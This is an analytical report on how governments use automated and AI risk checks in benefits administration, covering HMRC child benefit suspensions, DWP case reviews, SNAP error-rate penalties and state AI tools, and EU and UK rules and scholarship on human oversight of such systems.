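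Two other changes made matters worse. Travellers to most European countries now received a form with 73 questions, up from 14 in the pilot. The Home Office also searched five years of travel instead of 12 months, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. As a result, HMRC could suspend a parent's child benefit over an absence that had ended before the child was born.

HMRC later ran a simpler payroll check on the suspended claims and cleared 5,327 people, about 37% of the eligible people it had suspended. An earlier check would have spared them. HMRC would still have suspended 18,467 other claims, about half of them from eligible people, a higher share than the 39% in the pilot. Dropping the check therefore explains much of the harm but probably not all of it.

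HMRC attributes the difference from the pilot to a later decision to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone. The National Audit Office agrees that this probably made the check easier to pass. Some people who had emigrated may therefore have kept the benefit, but the pilot's document requirement may also have cut off eligible people who could not find their documents. Re-examining a random sample from each stage would help show which happened more often.

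In Northern Ireland the data were hardly usable. HMRC opened enquiries into 826 people there and found 744 of them, or 90%, eligible.

HMRC told the auditors that it had automated none of these decisions and that staff had made each suspension by hand. Their involvement did not help much, because the process no longer gave them the payroll record before the payment stopped. They had a travel match and guidance on what to do with it. Allegheny's call workers could investigate a wrong score, but HMRC had brought in temporary staff to run a process that lacked the most useful means of investigating a wrong match, a payroll check before suspension.

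Claimants alerted HMRC to the problem by telephone. HMRC handled 132 calls about the scheme in the week of 15 September and 2,156 in the week of 13 October, by which time it knew something was wrong. It still opened 5,240 enquiries the following week, more than in any other week, and stopped opening new ones only at the end of October. Complaints about child benefit had not risen, so an agency that monitored only complaints would have missed the problem.

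### Why the counts differ

The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*, the press release for the investigation, says HMRC suspended payments to over 8,000 eligible claimants without warning. Reports earlier in the year gave much higher numbers. Vanakkam London's *ஆயிரக்கணக்கான பெற்றோரின் Child Benefit நிறுத்தம்* (2026), a Tamil-language news report from January, said more than 63% of about 24,000 people still lived in Britain, which would be about 15,000. The Detail, one of the two news outlets that exposed the scheme, put the number above 17,000 in *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*.

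HMRC has since updated its own count to about 14,400 eligible claimants and 9,300 ineligible ones, with about 100 cases still open, according to a September letter from its chief executive to a parliamentary committee (Marks, 2026).

| Source | Eligible people suspended | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| National Audit Office, press release | Over 8,000 | Apparently the 8,829 whom HMRC confirmed through its enquiries |
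| National Audit Office, full report | 14,156 | Those 8,829 and the 5,327 cleared by the payroll check |
| Marks, July 2026 figures | About 14,400 | The same groups, after further decisions and reconsiderations |
| Vanakkam London, January 2026 | About 15,000 | An early percentage applied to all the suspensions |
| The Detail | Over 17,000 | Unclear |

The best figure is about 14,400. HMRC had also suspended payments to the 5,327 people in the payroll group, so leaving them out understates the harm. Even the press release says in a note that 59% of the 23,794 were eligible. The January percentage was only slightly too high, but no later count supports 17,000. HMRC seems to have revised its early data, since Beyond the Vote (2026), a site that summarises parliamentary documents, quotes a March letter in which HMRC refers to newly "assured data".

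The final number could still rise a little. HMRC listed 9,600 people as ineligible in March but 9,300 by late July, because some had produced more evidence and regained their benefit.

HMRC says the first rollout saved £60 million. It had at first expected savings of £128 million from the first year. The £60 million works out to about £6,300 for each of the roughly 9,500 ineligible claims, or more than four years of payments for one child, so the estimate evidently counts much more than one year's benefit.

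By April 2026, HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, an average of £63 each. They were about one in 280 of the eligible people whose payments it had suspended. People had to show financial loss or distress to receive compensation, though HMRC cites the low total as a sign that few claimants had a bad experience. HMRC restored the missing payments in full but could not tell the auditors how long people had waited on average. Its monthly figures suggest that about 1,600 eligible claimants still had no confirmation at the end of December.

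### Sorting the repairs

HMRC changed the scheme within two to four weeks of noticing the problems, and again before relaunching it in March 2026.

| Remedy | Main changes |
|---|---|
| Technical fix | HMRC restored the payroll check, added ferry and Channel Tunnel records, and excluded Northern Ireland claimants who had travelled to Ireland |
| Human oversight | Staff could accept a claimant's word by telephone, without documents |
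| Institutional reform | Claimants got a month to reply before any suspension, and a new group led by directors took charge of child benefit compliance |

The payroll check shows how these types of remedy overlap. It is a technical fix because it adds better data to the selection, but in the pilot it also depended on experienced staff who could interpret gaps in wages. HMRC had dropped the check because of a staffing problem, and nobody was clearly responsible for preventing that. HMRC later trained the new staff to do a simpler version in a matter of weeks.

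A month's notice would probably have prevented more harm than the payroll check. Let *E* be the number of eligible people in the enquiries, *k* the share whom a payroll check removes, and *r* the share of the rest who answer in time. The number who wrongly lose their payments is

$$E(1-k)(1-r)$$

In the first rollout, *E* was about 14,400 people, and HMRC suspended payments to all of them. With *k* at 37%, the payroll check alone would have reduced the number suspended to about 9,100. Notice alone would have reduced it further if more than 37% of people had replied within the month. If 80% had replied, about 2,900 people would have lost their payments with notice alone, and about 1,800 with both safeguards.

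Giving notice also costs money, because HMRC keeps paying people who have left the country. Four more weeks of payments to 9,300 ineligible claimants would have cost about £1 million if each had one child and £1.7 million if each had two, though HMRC could have tried to recover the money. Compared with the £60 million in savings, that seems a small cost for not cutting off thousands of families by mistake.

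The governance changes are harder to judge. The cross-government board that approved the data sharing had no power over how HMRC used the matches afterwards, and HMRC did not tell it about the dropped check. The board now asks agencies once a year whether they have changed anything, but this might not have caught a change made in May that had caused harm by October.

### Results since the relaunch

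HMRC restarted with 50 new enquiries a week, and a second team checked every case. By 27 July 2026 it had opened almost 4,100 enquiries and closed about 650. Marks reports that almost half of the closed cases were ineligible, compared with 39% in the first rollout.

This is a modest improvement and may not last. In the first rollout, 8% of the cases closed by December were ineligible, but the share rose to 41% by February because HMRC generally cleared the eligible people first. The share among 650 early cases could also change substantially. Marks did not say how many eligible people had lost their payments under the new process. That figure would be a much better test of the repairs.

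About half the people who receive a letter are therefore still entitled to their benefit. Recipients can now reply before the money stops, and they need two kinds of evidence instead of four.

HMRC is still under pressure to find savings. It now expects to save less than the roughly £350 million it had forecast over five years, and wants to make up some of the difference by searching a longer period of travel. Marks promises to exclude absences from before a claim began and not to investigate anyone twice for the same absence. HMRC will need both safeguards, given the problems its unplanned five-year search caused in 2025.

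### Universal Credit reviews and the models behind them

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays Universal Credit, also says that its staff make every decision. Its largest checking programme is Targeted Case Review, in which an official asks a claimant to prove that their circumstances are as they reported. Stevens explains in *DWP’s Targeted Case Review* that the programme followed an exercise to re-verify 900,000 awards made during the pandemic, when the department had relaxed its checks.

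Claimants have 14 days to send their evidence, which may include documents several years old, and can lose their benefit if they don't, according to the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group at York Law School. Polish Express' *Inwazyjne kontrole osób na zasiłkach i emerytów. Nowe uprawnienia DWP* reported the Lab's description.

The Lab's finding that only 21% of reviews identify a payment error matches the department's own data. DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* counts 243,600 incorrect claims in 1,149,940 reviews over three financial years, so about 906,000 reviews found nothing wrong. The share of incorrect claims fell from 32% in the first year to 24% and then 20% as the programme grew. The 21% figure is not a fraud rate, since a claim can be incorrect because of an honest mistake.

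According to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), the reviews saved an estimated £581 million by March 2025. This was 11% more than the department had expected, even though the reviews found errors less often than expected. The savings come to about £500 per review, before subtracting costs to the department or claimants. By November 2026, the department put the total at £1.7 billion, according to IBTimes UK.

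In December 2024 a minister told parliament that the department did not use algorithm-driven risk scoring to select these cases, according to Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2024), but in 2026 it began testing a machine-learning model for that purpose. Before that test, a risk-based system already assessed Universal Credit claims and suggested cases for review, according to legal researchers quoted in *‘There will always be a human intervention’ ... in targeted case reviews*, a thread on a forum for welfare advisers. The minister may not have counted this system as algorithm-driven risk scoring.

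In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, and what the results were for groups protected by equality law. DWP replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it did not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and gave no figures for any group. But DWP also says that case reviews are not fraud investigations, so its reply could be accurate even if a model chose every case for review.

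### The fairness analyses

DWP has more of a track record with an older model that looks for suspicious requests for Universal Credit advances, which are loans for new claimants awaiting their first payment. The Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems, says committee* reports that an automated system for checking advances discriminated against older people, disabled people and people of certain nationalities. After criticism from a parliamentary committee, the department agreed to publish its analyses of bias. It also promised that teams who do not run the models would oversee them, according to The Stack's *Don’t worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs*.

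The department published an assessment of the advances model in July 2025, covering the year to that March. A minister cited it in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* as showing that the model was about three times better than a control group at identifying high-risk requests. Comparison with a control group is good practice, and Amsterdam's pilot lacked one. But the ratio does not show how often the model is wrong. For example, if 5% of the control requests were high-risk, 15% of the model's selections would be high-risk and 85% would not. Better overall performance also does not rule out unequal treatment. As in Amsterdam, whether the model appears to treat people unequally can depend on which measure of fairness the department uses.

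The model has also saved little. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quotes the department's former permanent secretary, who told MPs that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, through about 7,000 requests that staff reviewed and rejected. He credited other controls with preventing much more fraud.

DWP used to put claims on hold when its fraud model flagged them. *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out* reports that it stopped doing so routinely after complaints from claimants and politicians. As with child benefit, changing the suspension rule helped claimants a good deal, whether or not the flags became more accurate.

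DWP has also discussed using the Home Office travel data. In October 2026 it used a new law for the first time to make banks flag accounts that suggest undeclared savings or long stays abroad, according to DWP's *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive*. The department rightly says that a flag is not a sign of wrongdoing, but HMRC also knew that a travel record did not prove anything when it suspended child benefit payments.

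### What a human decision protects

DWP leaves every decision to its staff and promises that they will support vulnerable people through a review. It says some of the model's criteria must stay secret so that people cannot evade them. Its permanent secretary, Sarah Healey, has said that the trial falls under existing equality safeguards and that the department will consider alternatives if the model performs poorly.

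A human decision at the end of a review can prevent a wrongful cut, for example when an official accepts an unusual tenancy agreement or sees that two bank accounts belong to the same person. But by then the claimant has already spent up to two weeks looking for documents and worrying about the rent. For the 79% whose claims are correct, the best possible outcome is that their payments stay the same.

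The review itself seriously harms some people. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) reports that the department repeatedly reviewed a woman although it knew of her history of suicidal thoughts. In *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) present the first empirical study of the reviews, which draws on interviews with 22 claimants. These sources can reveal kinds of harm but cannot show how common they are.

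A better selection model could reduce this burden, and this is the strongest argument for DWP's trial. If a share *h* of reviews finds an error, then finding *F* errors requires this many reviews of correct claims:

$$F\,\frac{1-h}{h}$$

If 20% of the claims it reviews are incorrect, the department has to review 720,000 correct claims to find 180,000 incorrect ones. If a model doubled that rate to 40%, the department would have to review only 270,000 correct claims to find the same number of incorrect ones. But if the department kept reviewing 900,000 claims a year because each review now saved more, it would still review 540,000 people whose claims were correct. Whether claimants benefit from the better model depends largely on how many reviews the department carries out, and it has promised £14.6 billion in savings from fraud, error and debt work by 2030–31.

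Officials could also check more records before they contact anyone. HMRC's pilot staff spared 527 people a suspension and a letter by looking at records the government already held. DWP could have an official check each case the model selects in the same way, and drop those that other records explain. This would take staff time, but it would let human judgement prevent the burden of an unnecessary review. The Administrative Fairness Lab wants other changes, including no more than one review a year for each person, a clearer explanation of why the department chose them, and narrower requests for documents.

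None of this would reveal whether the model selects some groups for review more often than others whose claims are equally accurate. An official who decides each case fairly would not see that pattern, and could not undo it by approving the claim. To detect it, DWP could review a random sample alongside the model's selections and publish how often it reviewed people with correct claims in each group. This would not reveal the criteria it wants to keep secret.

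## American food assistance: penalties for errors and the purchase of AI checks

American states have a harsher reason to look for errors than DWP, which has promised its government savings from catching them. From October 2027, states that make too many mistakes in food assistance will generally have to pay part of its cost. Several are buying AI tools to check cases, for a tiny fraction of what they could owe.

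The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), often called food stamps, helped 42.4 million people buy groceries in the 2025 fiscal year and paid out $95.8 billion. States decide who qualifies and how much each household gets, but until now the federal government has paid for all the benefits.

### What the payment error rate counts

Each state reviews a random sample of households receiving SNAP, about 50,000 a year nationwide. Reviewers check records, interview the household and work out what it should have received. The US Department of Agriculture re-examines about half of these cases, according to its *SNAP Quality Control*, and adjusts the state's result if its own findings differ.

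Kevin Corinth, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, sets out the formula. In Corinth (2026), in *Paying for Payment Errors*, *B<sub>i</sub>* is what household *i* received and *B<sub>i</sub>*\* is what it was due. The payment error rate is

$$R=\frac{\sum_i |B_i-B_i^*|}{\sum_i B_i}$$

The payment error rate counts both overpayments and underpayments, so a household that is due $300 adds $100 to the errors whether it receives $400 or $200. Errors of $58 a month or less count as zero if the household was eligible. Most errors are unintentional, and either the agency or the household may have made them, so the rate does not measure fraud. The national rate for 2025 was 10.62% (USDA, 2026).

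If the state wrongly rejects the same household, its payment error rate does not rise. Under the federal regulation, eCFR's *Determination of State agency program performance*, that rate is based on "active" cases, meaning households that receive benefits. Denials go into a separate rate for "negative" cases. APHSA (2026), the association of state human services agencies, says the payment error rate does not measure timeliness either.

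The separate case and procedural error rate was 44.52% in 2023, according to USDA's *SNAP Quality Control Annual Reports*. The rate also counts late decisions and procedural mistakes, so it does not mean that 45% of the households that states turned away were eligible. New Mexico Health Care Authority's *SNAP Performance Report* explains that an unclear notice makes a case an error even if the denial was right. Still, the rate has nearly doubled since 2016, which suggests that something is going wrong with denials, and states' new bills will not depend on the rate.

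The Contrarian describes a father who was living in his car in El Paso with his young daughter when Texas denied them food stamps in late 2022. They qualified, and legal aid lawyers later traced the denial to the state's automated eligibility system. A mistake like that would not have raised Texas's payment error rate.

### What crossing a threshold costs

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 makes each state pay between 0% and 15% of its SNAP benefits, depending on its payment error rate. For a state that issues $2 billion a year, roughly as much as Arizona, the bands work out like this:

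| Payment error rate | State's share of benefits | Yearly cost to the state |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% | $0 |
| 6% to just under 8% | 5% | $100 million |
| 8% to just under 10% | 10% | $200 million |
| 10% or more | 15% | $300 million |

A state with an error rate of 10.1% has about $202 million in errors. Eliminating slightly more than $2 million of them would save it $100 million a year. Chance could also determine whether the state saves that money, because the sample averages just under 1,000 cases per state.

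The older federal penalty was much milder. It applied only if a state's error rate was clearly more than 5% above the national rate for at least two years in a row, and it charged the state 10% of the value of errors above a 6% rate. At a 12% error rate, the state with $2 billion in benefits would have owed $12 million under that formula, compared with $300 million under the new law.

The first payments are due for fiscal year 2028, which begins on 1 October 2027. States can choose their 2025 or 2026 error rate for that year. From fiscal year 2029, the rate from three years earlier will apply.

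States with the highest error rates are temporarily exempt. A state whose rate was above 13.33% in 2025 pays nothing until fiscal year 2029, and one above that level in 2026 pays nothing until 2030. A state at 13.4% is therefore temporarily better off than one at 13.3%. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance* calls this unfair and urges Congress to delay the whole scheme. Congress had not done so by late November 2026, when Can We Still Govern?'s *The Looming SNAP Crisis No One Is Talking About* still gave October 2027 as the starting date.

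Nine states had SNAP error rates below 6% in 2025, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *How a high error rate in SNAP food aid could impact Oregon* (2026). Six other states and the District of Columbia had rates above 13.33%. The remaining 35 states have the most to gain from lower error rates in 2026.

The law also made it more expensive for states to avoid errors. In October 2026 the federal government cut its share of states' administrative costs from 50% to 25%, so a state that keeps the same staff and computers now pays 50% more for them.

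### Who might lose out

Corinth shows that turning people away lowers a state's error rate only in some cases. Enrolling a household lowers the rate if the expected error, as a share of the household's benefit, is below the state's current rate. Enrolling a pensioner with a fixed income lowers the rate because the state can easily calculate her benefit correctly. Enrolling someone like the café worker, whose hours change every week, may raise it even if she is clearly poor enough to qualify.

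Suppose the $2 billion state has an error rate of 10.4%, but the rate among households with irregular pay is 20%. If the state stopped paying $81 million in benefits to those households, its overall rate would fall just below 10% and its bill would drop from $300 million to about $192 million. People would have been entitled to at least $65 million of the lost benefits. This could happen without any official intending it, since demanding more documents from people with irregular pay could have much the same effect.

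For households already receiving SNAP, the formula penalises overpayments less than underpayments, because an overpayment increases the total benefits in the denominator, while an underpayment reduces them. In a state with a 10% error rate, underpaying a household by $100 raises the rate as much as overpaying it by $122. The danger is mainly for people trying to get into the programme or stay in it.

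There is no good evidence yet on how states have responded. The number of households on SNAP fell by 9.9% between June 2025 and April 2026, and by half in Arizona. Corinth compared states by how much they stood to gain from a lower error rate. The number of households fell by 10.3% on average in the states with the most to gain, or 9.0% without Arizona. It fell by 7.0% in states that already had low error rates and by 7.2% in those with very high rates.

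The differences are in the direction one would expect if the penalty were driving people out of the program, but they are small and not statistically significant. The comparison also cannot detect an effect common to all states. The same law expanded work requirements, which probably explain some of the decline.

### What states are buying

In November 2026, the news outlet Proof News published Rebecca Plevin's investigation of these purchases. Marketplace, which interviewed her, calls the systems untested. Blake's Newsweek article, *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, reports many of Plevin's findings. *Mississippi enhances income verification for SNAP recipients* (Dilworth, 2026) reports that a fifth state, Mississippi, is buying something simpler.

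| State | What the software does | Reported cost | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Combines AI with written rules to look for inconsistencies before staff approve a case | Not reported | In use |
| Nevada | Gives each case a monthly risk score so that staff can check the riskiest first | About $1 million | In use |
| West Virginia | The same product as Nevada's | Nearly $900,000 | Fully running by early 2027 |
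| Florida | Uses machine learning to find errors | $4 million approved | Planned |
| Mississippi | Collects pay data from payroll accounts that applicants choose to connect | $6 million for income checks | Being introduced |

Officials in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia say caseworkers still make the decisions. That is reassuring only if caseworkers have time to investigate a flag and can safely dismiss it.

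The published results give little information about the tool's accuracy. David Knezek, a senior Michigan official, told state senators in March that the tool had carried out 17,500 reviews in three months. Blake's article implies that these reviews found $150,000 in potential errors, or about $9 per review. But Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) links the $150,000 to about 1,500 reviews, or about $100 per review. Both figures are for potential errors, and the state has not disclosed how often the tool wrongly flags a case.

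In July, the ACLU of Michigan (2026), a civil liberties group, cited MiDAS when it asked the state for records about the tool. One of its lawyers wanted to know whether the tool makes more mistakes when an application is complicated or the applicant's first language is not English, and whether Michigan had obtained federal approval.

Nevada's supplier, SAS (2026), reports that caseworkers found $130,000 in monthly overpayments during the first two months. Nevada faces a possible bill of $52 million. If that is 5% of its benefits, the state pays out about $1.04 billion a year. On that basis, preventing $130,000 in overpayments every month would lower its error rate by 0.15 percentage points. Officials hope that the software and a separate system for monitoring incomes will lower the rate by up to two points. The early results may improve, but they are well short of that goal.

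Nevada also says the software has not led to any wrongful denials or delays. To be sure of this, the state would need to look for wrongful denials among people who never complained.

States already have the data for a much better test of these tools. Their quality reviewers have worked out the correct benefit for thousands of sampled households without relying on the tools. A state could run its software on those files and count both the errors it finds and the correct cases it flags. A randomised trial like Colorado's could then show whether caseworkers who see the flags wrongly deny benefits to more people than those who don't.

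But a state has little financial reason to wait for such a test. In the $2 billion state, where getting below a threshold saves $100 million, a $1 million tool pays for itself if it raises the chance of doing so by one percentage point. Michigan's penalty fund gave its unemployment agency a similar incentive. In both programmes the state can gain from acting on a flag, and in SNAP it pays no penalty if a wrong flag leads to a denial.

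### Catching errors before they become debts

The states have a good argument that earlier checks help recipients too. Federal law requires households to repay overpayments, and CBS News' *The Trump administration says the food stamp program is rife with fraud* reports that states typically collect the money by reducing the monthly benefit. If a caseworker enters the rent wrongly and a family receives $90 too much each month for ten months, the family owes $900. Software that spots the mistake before the first payment prevents this debt.

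Michigan's tool is well suited to this because it checks cases before approval. Nevada's monthly scores may come after one or two payments, but this is still far better than a Robodebt letter about wages from years earlier. The tools could also find households receiving too little, although Nevada's result covers only overpayments.

The argument is weaker for families whose applications were correct, because they gain nothing from the check and may wait longer for money they need for food. Whether early checking helps recipients overall depends on how many of these families the software flags and how quickly staff clear them.

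Mississippi might be able to prevent some errors by changing its reporting rule, without checking anyone. It is the only state that relies entirely on "change reporting", which requires households to report changes in income, address or household size within ten days. Most states require immediate reports only of major changes in income. Critics say Mississippi's rule contributes to its high error rate and causes eligible families to lose assistance. Some legislators tried and failed to adopt the simpler rule in 2026, and the legislature put $6 million into software for verifying incomes.

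### Missouri's unanswered calls

None of these tools would have helped people in Missouri who could not get through on the telephone. SNAP applicants must complete an interview. Missouri had federal permission not to schedule appointments, so it sent applicants a letter telling them to ring its call centre within five days of applying. Anyone who had not completed the interview within 30 days could be rejected, however poor they were.

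Some applicants called 10 or 20 times without success. Callers abandoned 32% of the calls that reached the interview queue, and missed interviews accounted for nearly half of all denials. In *Holmes v. Knodell*, a federal judge ruled that the state had violated applicants' right to due process. Daw, Pache and Zhou (2026), in *Due Process on Hold*, believe this was the first time a court had found that an operational system such as a call centre had violated due process.

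They contrast it with *Barry v. Lyon*, in which an automated match had added an eligibility condition that federal law did not allow. Michigan could fix that by removing the match. Missouri had no unlawful code to remove, because its denials resulted from having too few staff to answer the calls.

Daw and colleagues use *queueing theory*, the mathematics of waiting lines, to work out what would help. The standard formula for staffing call centres assumes that people who hang up are gone for good. SNAP applicants usually call back, because they need the food and have nowhere else to apply. If *n* people need an interview, a share *a* of calls end in hanging up and a share *r* of those callers try again, a simple estimate of the total number of calls is

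$$\frac{n}{1-ar}$$

If *a* is 32%, as in Missouri, and everyone who hangs up keeps calling until they get through, 1,000 applicants make about 1,470 calls. A planner who assumed that the 320 people who hung up the first time would not call back would expect to hold 680 interviews, although all 1,000 people need one. The centre would then have too few staff, more people would hang up, and their repeat calls would make the queue even longer.

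Missouri had 200 to 300 staff divided among several tasks, and estimated that it needed more than 400 just to answer 80% of calls within two minutes. It was already struggling to keep staff. Daw and colleagues fitted their model to call data from the court documents and found that the state could achieve the same improvement with fewer new employees if it also made other changes, such as shortening calls or requiring households to renew their benefits less often, since each renewal needs another interview.

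A more accurate eligibility model would not have helped applicants whose telephone calls went unanswered. A reviewer at the end of the process would not have helped much either, because the file would correctly show that the applicant had not been interviewed. The reviewer would have had to ask why, and then find someone to hold the interview. The right to a hearing could help an applicant who appealed, but it would not shorten the queue for everyone else.

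Letting people call for an interview when it suits them can help. Daw and colleagues cite an experiment in Los Angeles in which on-demand interviews increased approvals by 6%. Missouri used a similar arrangement but did not have enough staff to answer the calls.

AI checks could shorten or lengthen these queues. If they save caseworkers time reading files, an agency could move staff to the telephones. But every flag that leads to a request for another payslip may prompt a call, and false flags would add callers who had done nothing wrong. An agency testing such a tool should therefore measure waiting times and missed interviews as well as payment errors.

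### Paying contractors from denied care

The incentive to refuse help may be more direct in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. Its WISeR programme, introduced in six states on 1 January 2026, uses AI to screen certain services that doctors have ordered, before treatment or payment. The Contrarian's opinion piece reports that the programme's contractors are paid from the savings their denials produce.

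Under the SNAP law, a state loses money if its payments are too high or too low, so it has a reason to calculate them accurately once a household is enrolled. By contrast, a contractor paid only from the savings on denied medical treatment would gain from a denial whether or not the patient needed the treatment. If its fee were 10%, it would earn $500 by refusing a $5,000 procedure.

Medicare could take back the contractor's fee whenever a patient won an appeal, but that would be a weak deterrent if few patients appealed. About one in 14 of Michigan's fraud cases was decided on appeal. If the same share of wrongful denials were overturned, the contractor would keep 93% of its fees for wrongful denials. Requiring a clinician to approve each denial would help more if the clinician's employer did not profit from denials. Medicare could also charge the contractor for every wrongful denial that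 independent doctors found in random checks.

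## Laws that require human oversight and proposals for institutional oversight

A law requiring a clinician to approve each Medicare denial would be similar to European law, which has for years required human involvement in many automated decisions about people. The EU has since added more detailed requirements for AI systems, including those used to decide benefits, but has delayed these requirements until at least December 2027. Ben Green argues that human oversight should not be the main safeguard, because people cannot do what these laws require.

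### What the laws require

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. Stopping someone's benefit clearly has such effects. The article makes exceptions when the person explicitly consents, when a contract makes the automation necessary, and when EU or national law authorises it with safeguards. The last exception matters most for benefit decisions, because a government that wants to automate them can pass a law permitting it.

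The law is less clear about how much an official must do before a decision stops being "solely" automated. Official guidance quoted by Green says that human involvement must be more than "a token gesture". In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice went further and held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient draws strongly on it. An agency whose officials nearly always follow a risk score may therefore need a law that permits automated decisions, even if an official signs every letter.

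The EU AI Act regulates the AI system as well as the decision. Under Article 14, developers must design a high-risk AI system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, reject or reverse its outputs, and stop it. Under Article 26, the agency using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes public authorities' use of AI to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.

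Adding a genuine human review lets an agency avoid Article 22, but not the AI Act. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not by itself stop a system from being high-risk, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The exception for narrow or preparatory tasks never covers profiling, so an agency would struggle to use it for a model that scores individual claimants.

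But unlike the GDPR, the AI Act may not cover some of the most harmful kinds of software. Its definition of AI is not meant to include programs that only apply rules written by people, as Robodebt's averaging and Michigan's logic trees did.

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but largely replaced it with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations can now leave most significant decisions to software alone if they tell the person, let them respond, and let them contest the decision and have a human reconsider it. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, and these limits should cover many disability claims. The act counts a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, and ministers can make regulations about what that phrase covers.

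For many benefit claims, Britain has therefore moved from restricting automated decisions in advance to correcting them afterwards. Such corrections depend on people complaining, and very few of Robodebt's recipients made formal complaints.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

The AI Act's oversight duties for benefit systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it came into force six days before that date.

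| Duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GDPR limits on solely automated decisions | Apply |
| Britain's replacement rules | Apply, since February 2026 |
| AI Act: helping staff to understand AI | Applies, in a weaker form |
| AI Act: human oversight of new high-risk benefit systems | Delayed to 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act: human oversight of benefit systems already in use by then | Delayed to 2 August 2030, or until a significant redesign if that comes sooner |

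Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that an EU law can be "in force" before its duties become "applicable", which is when regulators can enforce them. News reports can therefore make the rules look stricter than they are. Legal 500 says lawmakers granted the delay because technical standards were late and some countries had not set up their regulators.

An agency that launches a benefit model in November 2027 could run it for almost three years before having to meet Article 14. The training rules have also changed, so organisations must take steps to improve their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) points out that the stricter duty to use competent, trained overseers remains in Article 26. That duty also does not apply until the end of 2027.

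One amendment to the AI Act could help agencies find errors sooner. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that organisations using any AI system may now process sensitive personal data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A city would need such data to repeat Amsterdam's tests for ethnic groups, because it must know who belongs to each group.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

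Green collected 41 documents about how people should oversee government algorithms and sorted them by what they ask for.

| Approach | Documents | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made solely by software | 20 | An agency can comply by having someone approve each result without checking it |
| Insist that officials keep their discretion | 14 | People tend to override software in the wrong cases |
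| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | No document defines it, and its usual ingredients are ineffective or very hard to achieve |

All the documents in the first group are enacted or proposed laws. Twelve let people request human review of a decision, but Green objects that this review comes after the harm and helps only those who know to ask for it. Ten of the 14 documents in the second group concern American risk scores in criminal justice and Allegheny County's child-welfare tool. The survey is therefore good evidence of the forms that oversight rules take, but not of how common each form is in benefits law.

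Documents that call for meaningful oversight usually state that reviewers should have the power to disagree with the system, understand how it works, and routinely weigh other information. Green argues that officials in most high-stakes settings already have the power to disagree and often use it badly. Explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more, and training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Police in London believed a live facial recognition system's matches about three times as often as the matches were right, even though nobody had told them to follow the system.

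He traces the problem to a mismatch between the staff's skills and their responsibilities. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge whether its predictions are sound, which can be harder than making the predictions.

This reasoning is weaker where officials have information that the software lacks, as in Allegheny and the Colorado trial. Green mentions Allegheny only in passing, and the Colorado trial came three years after his article. His evidence justifies requiring agencies to prove that their reviewers can catch errors, but it does not show that review must fail.

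Green's other main claim is that oversight rules make bad systems easier to defend. If people believe an official will catch the mistakes, they may accept a system they would otherwise reject. His example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score when sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score has no use if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and needs to be accurate if it does.

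Oversight can also shift blame to front-line staff. Detroit police arrested a man because of a plainly wrong facial recognition match. Their chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies that supplied the system more responsible than the detective, who had not chosen it. Australia's health department similarly blamed assessors for poor aged-care results.

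In these cases, officials defended automated systems by pointing to human oversight, but this does not show that they would have dropped the systems without it. Australia made its aged-care tool binding with no override, so agencies may be willing to use a system without that safeguard. Amsterdam abandoned its model even though officials checked every flag.

### Green's alternative: justify the system, then seek approval

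Green proposes *institutional oversight*, in which an agency must get approval for a high-stakes system before using it. He does not want to remove officials and leave the software to decide.

In the first stage, the agency writes a report justifying the system. It must rule out uses that would be unjust no matter how accurate the software was. Green includes facial recognition by police among these. For other uses, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how far rigorous tests show that the algorithm can be trusted. The examples in this table are not Green's.

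| | Little need for discretion | Much need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly people decide, with software only where research shows that it helps (finding undeclared income from annual pay totals) | People decide alone (judging whether someone who never replied intended fraud) |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly software decides (calculating a benefit from verified pay records) | Mainly people decide, with software only where research shows that it helps (choosing which reports of child abuse to investigate) |

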